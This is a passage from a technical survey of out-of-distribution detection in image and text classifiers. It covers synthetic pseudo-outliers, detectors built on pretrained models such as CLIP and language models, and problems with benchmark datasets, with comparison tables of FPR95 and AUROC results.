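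$$t' = t + \gamma\,\frac{t-\mu}{\lVert t-\mu \rVert}$$

Stable Diffusion then turns $t'$ into an image. The published step sizes $\gamma$ are very small, from 0.00001 to 0.00015, so unless the vectors are also tiny, the generator gets almost the same input as for the caption of a real training image. Chen and colleagues show examples that resemble the training classes without belonging to them, but other generated images may well be ID.

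The second kind is much simpler. An object-finding model locates the labelled object in a training picture, and FodFoM blurs that region, leaving only the background. It skips pictures in which the object fills more than half the frame. These images should teach the classifier not to recognise a boat by the water around it.

The classifier puts both kinds into an extra class and trains with an additional contrastive loss. At test time it ignores the extra class and applies energy with ReAct to the remaining logits. The table compares the methods on ImageNet-100, using the same classes and network type (ResNet-34). Every column except the last gives FPR95s.

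| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 33% | 48% | 51% | 64% | 49% | 89.5% |
| Energy with ReAct | 22% | 38% | 45% | 59% | 41% | 91.6% |
| VOS | 43% | 39% | 48% | 66% | 49% | 90.0% |
| NPOS | 54% | 54% | 60% | 9% | 44% | 89.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 24% | 37% | 40% | 54% | 39% | 92.0% |
| FodFoM | 36% | 34% | 39% | 42% | 38% | 92.5% |

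The two diffusion methods had the best average results, but ReAct was within one AUROC point of both without any retraining. For a developer with a network like this one, 19 extra hours of computing improved detection very little. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, where Dream-OOD had an average FPR95 of 40%, compared with 80% for plain energy.

FodFoM's ablation also raises doubts about the need for a generator. On a different selection of 100 ImageNet classes, with ResNet-50, its baseline had an FPR95 of 44.1%. Blurred objects alone reduced this to 35.5%, diffusion images alone to 36.3%, and the whole system to 33.4%. On CIFAR-100, however, diffusion images alone reduced FPR95 from 63.1% to 40.9%, while blurred objects alone reduced it only to 53.3%.

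### Mixing features

A much cheaper recipe is to average the features of two training examples from different classes. Seifi, Chumerin and colleagues (2023), in *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning*, reason that outliers often fall between known classes. A network that has never seen a motorcyclist, for instance, may place one between pedestrians and vehicles. Their pseudo-outlier is

$$f^{O} = \lambda f_i + (1-\lambda) f_j$$

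where $f_i$ is the feature vector of a training example, $f_j$ is the most similar vector from any other class, and $\lambda$ sets the proportions.

A two-dimensional example shows why the choice of $f_j$ matters. Suppose cars cluster around (0, 0), vans around (3, 0.5) and buses around (6, 0), and each cluster has a radius of 1. Mixing a car at (0, 0) equally with a bus at (6, 0) gives (3, 0), which is only 0.5 from the centre of the vans, so training on it as an outlier would teach the network to reject vans. If the car is mixed instead with its nearest neighbour from another class, say a van at (3, 0.5), the midpoint is (1.5, 0.25), which is about 1.5 from both centres and is a reasonable outlier. The proportions also matter, because with $\lambda = 0.9$ the mixture would be (0.3, 0.05), which is still well inside the car cluster.

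Seifi and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a network trained by contrastive learning. Adding mixed features lowered the average FPR95 over ten outlier datasets from 14.5% to 13.5% and barely changed the AUROC. The FPR95 fell from 41% to 36% on CIFAR-100 and from 27% to 14% on scenes, but it rose on six of the ten datasets, including handwritten digits (from 1.6% to 8.1%). Points between the classes evidently do little to help a network detect inputs that look like none of the classes.

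### Corrupting images and masking words

CSI had already shown, with rotated images, that an altered training image can serve as a negative example. In *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used altered images as the outliers in Outlier Exposure's loss. They cut an image into six to eight pieces and shuffled them, inverted some of its colour channels, blurred it until it was unrecognisable, or added speckled noise that was stronger where the image was brighter.

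A corruption used to make pseudo-outliers is supposed to change what the picture shows. Otherwise the pseudo-outlier is still an in-distribution (ID) example, and training the network to be unsure about it damages classification. Shuffling and heavy blurring meet this condition fairly well. Inversion and speckle are more doubtful, since a truck in the wrong colours is still a truck. A network trained on such images may learn to reject a covariate shift that it should tolerate.

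Unusually, they condensed each training set into a tiny artificial one, with 10 or 50 images per class. They report that, in this setting, corrupted images were at least as effective as a large collection of real web pictures when used as outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues, who used full datasets, had found that a network trained with noisy copies of in-distribution photographs learned only to recognise the noise.

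The equivalent for text is to mask or replace the words that reveal the class. "Set an alarm for seven" becomes "Set a *blank* for seven" or "Set a pizza for seven", which keeps the style of a real request but no longer has a supported intent. Replacing words at random can miss the important ones, which may be why it barely helped with removed intents in Zheng and colleagues' tests on Bixby. Targeted masking can also fail. Removing "alarm" from "Set an alarm to wake me at seven" leaves a sentence that anyone would still understand as a request for an alarm.

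### GCOS and the tests of 2026

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, tried to set the distance of the outliers explicitly. Their method, GCOS, finds the directions in which the features of a class vary least and moves away from the class mean $\mu$ along one of them:

$$z_{\text{ood}} = \mu + \alpha v$$

Vernekar and colleagues made outlier images in a similar way in 2019, by moving outside the directions in which training images vary. GCOS adds a rule for choosing the step $\alpha$. It measures the Mahalanobis distances of held-out ID features and picks $\alpha$ at random so that the outlier's distance falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those distances.

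The outlier is therefore about as far from the mean as the most unusual few per cent of real examples, but it deviates in only one direction. If the features followed a 128-dimensional Gaussian, $\alpha$ would be about 12.5 to 13 standard deviations in a direction where real features rarely go beyond three. Training then pushes the energies of these points away from those of real features.

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested it on outliers from the same field as the training data, such as new dog breeds similar to the known ones. The figures are AUROCs. NCIS, a 2024 extension of Dream-OOD, uses a normalizing flow to follow more complicated shapes in the data.

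| Training | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | Product defects | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 85.6% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 69.7% |
| VOS | 94.7% | 99.3% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 73.4% |
| NCIS | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 75.3% |
| GCOS | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 79.2% |

VOS made the detection of defects much worse than training without outliers, and Dream-OOD did the same for dog breeds. GCOS improved detection on all four, but its FPR95 was still 73% on retinal images with unfamiliar eye diseases. The differences on defects may be less reliable than they look, because all five methods' FPR95s there are multiples of 1/65, which suggests that they rest on only 65 images. The coloured digits are also an odd test for a classifier, because the outliers are familiar digits in swapped colours, so their correct labels have not changed.

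The paper also lists several post-hoc scores, but those figures are hard to trust. The largest logit usually gives results similar to the energy score, yet its AUROC on dog breeds was 58%, compared with 88% for energy without outliers. The two sets of results probably come from different networks or different test images.

Other re-runs also cast doubt on VOS. When Chen and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, its average FPR95 was 75%, compared with 71% for the plain energy score. On CIFAR-10, VOS averaged 33% and energy 31%, although VOS had a slightly higher AUROC.

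### What makes a pseudo-outlier useful

Distance from the ID data matters most. Du and colleagues compared several sources of outliers while developing VOS, using PASCAL VOC as ID data and COCO as outliers:

| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (plain energy) | 83.7% |
| Images blended from two known objects | 61–64% |
| Random background regions from the training pictures | 66.0% |
| ID features with added noise | 68.0% |
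| GAN-made images | 83.7% |
| Pure Gaussian noise as features | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |

The results in the second, third and fourth rows are far worse than those with no outliers, because these pseudo-outliers overlap with the ID data and the network has to give high and low scores to nearly the same points. Pure noise avoids this problem because it lies well away from the data. It is easy to separate, but it still achieved almost half of VOS's improvement. If a developer isn't sure how far away to place the outliers, placing them too far away is the less harmful mistake.

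It is hard to place pseudo-outliers at the right distance from the ID data by adjusting a single number. NPOS and Dream-OOD both sample around boundary points with a variance $\sigma^2$, and both perform worse when it is too large. Tao and colleagues attribute this to overlap with the ID data in NPOS, while Du and colleagues found that the pictures Dream-OOD generated had drifted too far from it. A large random step from the edge of one class can lead into another class or into empty space.

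Even a well-chosen setting produces some false outliers. *OVOR* (2024), which applies NPOS to a network that learns new classes in stages, reports that NPOS can return vectors that lie among the training samples. When Dream-OOD's tests blended the vectors for two class names, the generator usually produced an ordinary picture of a known class instead of something in between. A person can at least inspect images for such failures.

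*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) adds artificial objects to street photographs as outliers. Performance depended more on the quality of the annotations than on the number of outliers. Unlabelled objects in training pictures are a particular problem for object detection because the network learns to treat them as background.

Pseudo-outliers need variety because each method of making them covers only some directions away from the data. In the ImageNet-100 comparison, NPOS accepted 9% of textures but more than half of the images in each of the other three collections. On CIFAR-100, FodFoM's two kinds of image worked better together than separately, cutting the FPR95 to 35.3% before the contrastive loss was added.

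### Compared with real outliers

Three of these studies also trained on collected outliers. The table gives AUROCs.

| Study and ID data | No outliers | Pseudo-outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS, PASCAL VOC | 83.7% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Dream-OOD, CIFAR-100 | 77.1% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| Feature mixing, CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.6% |

Training with real outliers scored higher in every comparison, by 1.5 points or less. The order could change at the usual threshold: on CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD had a false positive rate (FPR95) of 40%, compared with 54% for training with 300,000 real images.

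These comparisons favour real outliers in one respect, since large collections of varied photographs exist for everyday objects and the test outliers were mostly photographs too. A developer working with retinal scans or factory parts may have no such collection, and Liznerski and colleagues found that random natural images did little to help detect defects. Pseudo-outliers also compare better when the outliers resemble the known classes. In Seifi and colleagues' test with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, mixed features and real images gave almost the same FPR95, at 36.0% and 36.4%, which means the detector accepted more than a third of the outliers in both cases.

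## 2021 onward: Detectors built on large pretrained models

Dream-OOD and FodFoM used large pretrained models to make training outliers, but a developer can also build the detector itself on such a model. Broad pretraining gives a network features for many things outside its eventual task, and those features can help distinguish new classes from known ones.

### Pretrained image classifiers

By 2021 several detectors could separate CIFAR-100 from house numbers with an AUROC of nearly 99%, but the best result against CIFAR-10 was about 85%. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised it to 96% with two existing scores, the MSP and the Mahalanobis distance. They applied these to vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. BiT in the table is the ResNet variant on which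 Wang and colleagues later tested ViM.

| Network, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT, larger ResNet-101 | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| Vision transformer with ResNet-50 layers | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
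| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels (DINO) | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

The larger BiT network classified images as accurately as the transformers but was clearly worse at detection, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the gain. The networks in the last two rows have similar accuracy, which suggests that using labels in pretraining added about four points to the detection score. As with the MOOD detector, the networks had probably learned to recognise some of the "unknown" classes during pretraining. But even the network pretrained without labels beat the earlier record. The researchers scored about 96% when they sorted the images by eye.

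Fort and colleagues improved detection further by using a few real outliers. They trained a small classifier on the network's features, with the outlier classes added to the known ones, and used the total probability of the known classes as the score. One outlier image from each CIFAR-10 class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%. This was an easy test for a supervised detector because the training outliers came from the same classes as the test outliers.

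Pretraining a transformer to fill in masked letters of DNA raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 65% to 77% on Ren and colleagues' bacteria dataset. However, the pretraining data included unlabelled sequences from bacteria outside the ten known classes, so some of the gain may come from exposure to outliers.

### Pretrained text classifiers

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, had found a similar change in text. They trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then used the MSP to detect five other kinds of text, including newsgroup posts and picture captions. A model that only counts words had an average AUROC of 54%. It scored 17% on newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident about them than about film reviews. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, had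 an average of 49% to 60%. BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, reached 88% to 89%.

The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because BERT learned from roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the GloVe word vectors in some of the weaker models were trained on about 840 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the text and the self-supervised training both contribute. The detectors were still far from reliable. At thresholds that caught 95% of outliers, the large version of BERT mistakenly flagged 31% of film reviews and RoBERTa 43%, even though RoBERTa had a slightly higher AUROC.

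### Matching pictures to names

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. It has one network for images and one for text, trained contrastively to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify pictures of cats and dogs, a developer writes "this is a photo of a cat" and "this is a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the sentence whose vector has the higher cosine similarity to the picture's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it requires the class names but no additional training images.

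CLIP can only assign an image to one of the class names it is given, so Fort and colleagues added the names of the outlier classes. They applied a softmax to the image's similarities with all the names and summed the probabilities of the known classes. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, adding CIFAR-10's ten class names raised the AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7%. With images of house numbers as the outliers, adding the single word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%. The method needs no example outliers, but the developer has to know what the outliers will be.

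Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, dropped that requirement. Their score, maximum concept matching (MCM), uses only the $K$ known names. If $s_i(x)$ is the picture's cosine similarity to the $i$-th name and $\tau$ is a temperature,

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

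This is the MSP with similarities in place of logits. CLIP's similarities behave differently from ordinary logits, which helps explain this choice despite the energy score's success. With many classes, the highest similarity is often about the same for a known object as for an outlier, but it stands further above the rest for a known object because an outlier tends to be about equally similar to every name. MCM uses $\tau=1$, a high temperature for numbers that differ by only a few tenths, so the score depends mainly on the gap between the top similarity and the average. ODIN's high temperature had the same effect.

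MCM gets worse as the list of known classes grows, because an outlier has more chances to resemble one of the class names. Ming and colleagues measured an average FPR95 across the same four collections of outliers of 0.3% with 10 ImageNet classes, 2.6% with 20 and 33% with 100. With all 1,000 classes, it is about 43%.

### NegLabel

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, went back to adding names, but chose names of unrelated things instead of the true outliers. Their method, NegLabel, starts with the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database. It compares each word's CLIP vector with those of the known class names and keeps the 10,000 words farthest from them. The score is the known names' share of the total:

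$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{s}_j(x)/\tau}}$$

Here $\tilde{s}_j(x)$ is the similarity to the $j$-th of the $M$ added names. The temperature is 0.01 because a picture's similarity is typically only about 0.3 to a matching text and 0.1 to an unrelated one.

Suppose the known classes are "dog" and "cat" and the added names are "kite" and "anvil":

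| | Picture of a dog | Picture of an aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "dog" | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Similarity to "cat" | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Similarity to "kite" | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Similarity to "anvil" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MCM | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| NegLabel | over 99.9% | 4.7% |

MCM ranks the pictures in the wrong order because the aeroplane looks more like a dog than a cat. For NegLabel, dividing the aeroplane's similarities by 0.01 gives 20, 12, 23 and 10. The known names contribute $e^{20}+e^{12}$, or about 0.49 billion, out of a total of 10.2 billion. The score is lower because "kite" matches the aeroplane better than either known name does, even though the aeroplane isn't a kite.

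Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain the large number of names. In it, each name either matches a picture or doesn't. Suppose an added name matches 1% of pictures of known classes and 2% of outliers. With 100 names, a known picture gets one match on average and an outlier gets two, so chance often reverses the order. With 10,000 independent names, the averages are 100 and 200 with standard deviations of only about 10 and 14, so chance rarely reverses it.

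Real names overlap in meaning, and the supply of suitable ones runs out. On ImageNet, the average FPR95 fell from 36% with 1,000 names to 25% with 10,000, then rose to 32% with 50,000, because a longer list has to include names closer to the known classes. Careful selection accounts for only part of the benefit, since 10,000 names picked at random, with no other refinements, gave a rate of 35%, well below MCM's. The full method also divides the names into 100 groups and averages the groups' scores, which limits the effect of a name that happens to match an image from a known class.

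NegLabel also tolerated covariate shift better than MCM when images of the known classes came from altered versions of ImageNet. Its score adds up the probabilities of all the known class names, so it doesn't fall when an unusual picture of a husky looks equally like a malamute. MCM's score falls in that case because the two names split the probability.

### Outlier names from a language model

WordNet's distant words may miss the outliers that are hardest to detect. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead ask a language model for things that *look like* the known classes. Their method, EOE, might ask for three categories that visually resemble a horse. If $p_i$ is the softmax probability of each name in the combined list, with the $K$ known names first, the score is

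$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x) = \max_{i \le K} p_i - \beta \max_{k > K} p_k$$

The second term adds a penalty for pictures that match a proposed name, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The names proposed by the language model don't have to match the actual outlier classes. In one test, outlier pictures of steam locomotives matched the proposed name "submarine" better than any known class.

These FPR95s all use ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID data and the same version of CLIP. Only the second row involves training on ImageNet.

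| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81% | 79% | 75% | 94% | 82% |
| Energy, CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 26% | 36% | 40% | 58% | 40% |
| MCM | 31% | 38% | 45% | 58% | 43% |
| EOE | 12% | 20% | 30% | 58% | 30% |
| NegLabel | 2% | 21% | 36% | 44% | 25% |
| EOE with the true outlier names | – | – | 13% | 24% | – |

CLIP was a better detector with added names than after fine-tuning on more than a million labelled pictures. EOE gained nothing on textures. NegLabel did better on them, perhaps because its list includes adjectives such as "striped", which describe textures better than object names do.

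The last row shows how much depends on finding the right names, but even the true names can leave many errors. Cao and colleagues also split collections of birds, cars, food and pets in half and used one half of the classes as outliers for the other. EOE's average FPR95 was 61%, compared with 69% for MCM and 40% with the true names. CLIP evidently can't distinguish some species of bird or models of car, whatever names it is given. EOE also uses different prompts for distant, near and closely related outliers, so the developer needs some idea of which kind to expect.

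Outlier names are in effect pseudo-outliers in words. CLIP puts text and pictures in the same vector space, so "submarine" marks a point outside the known classes, much as a sampled feature vector does in VOS. The names act as extra classes without any training, and a developer can read the list and delete a bad entry. Like other pseudo-outliers, names can be too close to the known classes or too far away. A name that overlaps with a known class causes false alarms, so in one test Cao and colleagues removed proposals whose similarity to a known name was above 85%. A name far from everything rarely matches an outlier closely.

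Recent work has tried both ends of that range. *NegAS* (2026), which extends the approach to object detection, uses a language model to generate candidates and, like NegLabel, keeps those least similar to the known classes. Words closely related to the known classes seem to work better when the outliers closely resemble those classes. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, close relatives proposed by a language model beat WordNet's distant words with all eight image-text models, though the true names did far better still.

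### Comparing a language model with its fine-tuned copy

A language model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. Zhang and colleagues use a pretrained language model as their guess at $p_{\text{out}}$. If $p_\theta$ is the original model and $p_{\theta'}$ is a copy fine-tuned on the ID text, the outlier score is

$$S(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}$$

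Fine-tuning on legal documents, for example, should raise the probability of a contract much more than that of a recipe, so the recipe gets the higher OOD score. Ren and colleagues' background model for DNA and images worked the same way, but they had to train it on corrupted ID data. A pretrained language model has learned from a wide range of real text, and anyone who has fine-tuned one already has both models needed to compute the ratio.

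The ratio also cancels the effect of length. Suppose a model fine-tuned on newsgroup posts assigns a log-probability of −900 to a long post and −40 to a one-line film review. By likelihood alone, the post looks far more unusual because it contains more words. If the original model assigns them −1,000 and −38, the logarithm of the ratio is −100 for the post and 2 for the review, which correctly ranks the review as more unusual.

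With the 20 Newsgroups collection as ID data and short film reviews as outliers, likelihood from the openly available 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of only 0.8%, probably in large part because of the reviews' length. The likelihood ratio scored 100%. Against full-length film reviews, likelihood scored 76% and the ratio 100%. These tests are easy because the outliers come from entirely different sources. The ratio's performance also seems to depend on model size, since an earlier study with smaller models found it worse than contrastive learning.

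Short questions are harder because they contain little text. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics. When they asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, it calculated a percentage of states and answered 30. They therefore had the model answer first, then applied the ratio to the question and answer together, which improved detection for some kinds of short question.

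### When fine-tuning hurts

Fine-tuning doesn't always help. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal et al., 2023) compared pretrained text models before and after fine-tuning on the ID data. According to Lang and colleagues' summary, a variety of detectors worked better with the original models when the outliers came from a different dataset. On the newsgroup tests, feature distances from an untuned RoBERTa gave AUROCs of 99% to 100%, compared with 95% to 98% after ordinary classification training.

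A plausible reason is that training for classification discards whatever doesn't help to separate the known classes, as with Li and colleagues' cats and dogs. Distant outliers differ from the ID data in many ways unrelated to the classes, such as style and subject, and an untuned model still represents these differences.

The finding may not hold for outliers close to the ID data. In Fort and colleagues' test with one image per outlier class, the AUROC was 98.7% with fine-tuning and 88.7% without it. That test used images and a supervised detector, so it doesn't contradict Uppaal and colleagues, but it is a reason to test a model with and without fine-tuning before choosing a version.

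### What counts as an outlier after broad pretraining

Defining OOD inputs by their difference from the training data no longer works for CLIP. It is hard to check whether CLIP's training data included a particular kind of picture, and for most purposes it doesn't matter. A system that uses CLIP to sort cats from dogs should reject a picture of an aeroplane, even though CLIP's training data surely included many of them.

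Ming and colleagues therefore define ID and OOD by the list of classes chosen for the task, not by the pretraining data. An aeroplane is OOD if the list is "cat, dog" and becomes ID when someone adds "aeroplane", although the model hasn't changed. For a fine-tuned language model, the equivalent boundary is the kind of text or question it is meant to handle. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put detectors based on large pretrained models in a separate category partly because the definition is changing. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, argue that such models have also made OOD detection harder to separate from neighbouring fields such as anomaly detection and open-set recognition.

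The new definition makes benchmark results harder to compare with older ones. Like the MOOD detector, MCM and NegLabel count as unsupervised even though their pretraining data may include thousands of pictures of the outlier classes, in this case with captions. A good score on familiar objects is weak evidence of how well a detector will handle a new kind of device or a newly discovered species, which may have neither pictures nor a name in the pretraining data. Lang and colleagues point out that language models have the same gap for anything that appeared after their training ended. EOE also fails if the language model can't interpret the known classes. Cao and colleagues suggest checking this first by prompting the model, and using MCM if it can't.

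A developer can also ask a multimodal model, such as GPT-4V or one of its successors, whether a picture belongs to any class on a list, instead of using similarity scores. Miyai and colleagues treat this as an emerging direction. If the model answers only yes or no, the developer has no threshold to adjust and can't trade missed outliers against false alarms. That requires a usable number, such as the probability the model assigns to "yes".

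*Fi-ImageNet-1k* used a model in roughly this way in 2026. GPT-5.4 described each doubtful picture and could name either an ImageNet class or something else. The description was one of five pieces of evidence, which also included a reverse image search, and human annotators made the final decision.

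## 2021–2026: What the benchmarks measured and whether the approach is sound

Papers that introduce a detector usually show it beating earlier ones on a few datasets. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on the same 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found that none was inherently better than the others. They used simple artificial datasets to show that the best method can depend on how the ID and OOD data are arranged. A method that did best on one pair could also fall behind when training data were scarce. They suggest that OOD detection may be too broad a problem and that researchers should study more specific kinds of outlier.

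OpenOOD v1.5's common rules made comparisons fairer, but they can't correct for flaws in the test images. Zhang and colleagues also added "full-spectrum" tests, in which the in-distribution data include altered pictures of known classes that the detector has to accept.

### Known objects among the outliers

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many everyday things that it is hard to find photographs without any of them. The team behind *In or Out?* took 400 random images from each of 12 popular outlier sets and looked for ImageNet objects. These are some of the results:

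| Outlier set | Images showing an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has one called "hay". In other cases, an object from an ImageNet class appears in the image by chance, such as a zebra among the striped textures or an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

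These images can make a better network score lower than a weaker one. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised some oranges in the background. Oranges are an ImageNet class, so the detector accepted the picture, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the oranges and predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its detector rejected the picture, which the test counted as correct.

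The effect on published figures is large. On Places, where 59.5% of the images show a known object, a perfect detector that accepted 95% of those images and rejected all others would have a reported FPR95 of about 57%. Yet in the 2022 comparison of ImageNet scores, energy with ReAct had an FPR95 of 34% on Places. If the sample of 400 is representative, the detector must have rejected at least about two-fifths of the images that showed a known object.

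Contamination also hid differences between detectors. Removing the contaminated images from four popular sets lowered the FPR95 of a vision transformer more with the Mahalanobis distance than with the MSP. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* used the same cleaned samples to test EVA02-L, a newer network. The network's best FPR95 fell from 40% on the full Species set to 15% on the cleaned sample, and from 25% to 9% on Places. OpenOOD's ImageNet tests include SSB-hard and Textures, so they also contain some contaminated images.

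*In or Out?* introduced a replacement called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and the researchers inspected every image. The best detector they tested was the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. It still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21k, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of the seals correctly, so the detector failed even though the photographs contain enough information to tell the two animals apart.

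### New classes or new styles

Outliers from another collection may also differ from the ID images in style, framing or image quality, and a detector can respond to those differences rather than to the new class. To avoid these differences, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) took the outliers for *ImageNet-OOD* from ImageNet-21k, whose images were collected in the same way as those for the 1,000 known classes. They excluded all living things and any class that contains, or is contained in, a known class. They then checked the rest by hand to remove lookalikes such as violas, which are hard to tell from violins in a photograph. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

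The table gives average AUROCs for 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, the images the detector should accept come from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of known classes.

| Score | Ordinary ImageNet, OpenImage-O | Ordinary ImageNet, ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
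| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

Several newer scores beat the MSP by three to six points on OpenImage-O, but none of the nine scores beat it by even one point on ImageNet-OOD. Every value in the last column is below 50%, so the detectors usually rated an artistic picture of a known class as further out of distribution than a photograph of an unknown class. The MSP made this mistake least often.

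A photograph of an ostrich shows the same sensitivity. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, the picture ranked above 99% of ImageNet-OOD images on the energy, ViM and ReAct scores. Afterwards it ranked above only 84%, 62% and 61%, respectively.

The team also applied the detectors to ResNet-50s with random weights. They reasoned that an untrained network has no training distribution, so the detectors should perform at chance on every test. They did on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred images as OOD and scored noisy ones as especially in-distribution. This shows that a network's architecture alone can make scores respond to image quality. The result is less clearly a failure for methods such as the Mahalanobis distance, because they compare a new image with stored features of real ImageNet pictures even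 when the network is untrained.

Even the small improvement from using the largest logit was of doubtful value. The largest logit ranked the new classes almost exactly as the MSP did, but gave higher scores to ImageNet pictures that the classifier had got wrong. This raises the AUROC in an OOD test, because those pictures count as ID, but it also makes the detector more likely to accept the classifier's mistakes. When Yang and colleagues counted wrong predictions as inputs to reject, the MSP scored 86.9% and the largest logit 84.1%.

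All 13 networks were convolutional and trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet, so the result may not apply to other networks. *In or Out?* found that, with the pretrained vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM clearly beat the MSP on NINCO.

### Recognising the dataset

A detector fitted on real outliers can exploit differences between datasets even more directly. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the benefit of fitting comes from learning to recognise a particular dataset. They fitted detectors on half of an outlier dataset and tested them on the other half, as researchers commonly do, then fitted the same detectors on different outlier datasets and repeated the test.

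For comparison, they needed a score that used no outliers at all. They took the squared Mahalanobis distance $d_c$ from an input to each class $c$, using scaled features as in Mahalanobis++, and computed

$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \mathrm{Var}_c\big(d_c(x)\big)$$

This outlier score is high when an input is far from its nearest class and about equally far from all the others. The table gives average AUROCs.

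| What they fitted on outliers | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| 13 weights on summary scores | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear classifier on all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

The linear classifier appeared to add almost ten points on ImageNet, but the gain was only 2.5 points on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the classifier fitted on real outliers did worse than the score that used none. Shafaei and colleagues' binary detector had failed in the same way in 2018.

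Lee and Kang traced the problem to information about individual classes. If many of the training outliers are pictures of textures that resemble ImageNet's honeycombs, a fitted detector can learn to flag anything close to "honeycomb", which won't help it detect an unfamiliar plant. To test this, they sorted each input's class distances from smallest to largest, which hides the class each distance belongs to. The average loss on a new dataset fell from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100.

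For a linear detector, they also derived a formula for the loss in separation between ID and OOD scores, measured in standard deviations:

$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the displacement from the average ID features to the average features of outlier dataset $t$, and $\theta_t$ is the angle between that displacement and the average displacement for the datasets used in fitting. The detector loses no separation on the new dataset if the two displacements point the same way, where the cosine is 1, and loses all of it if they are at right angles. Across 274 combinations of network and detector input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

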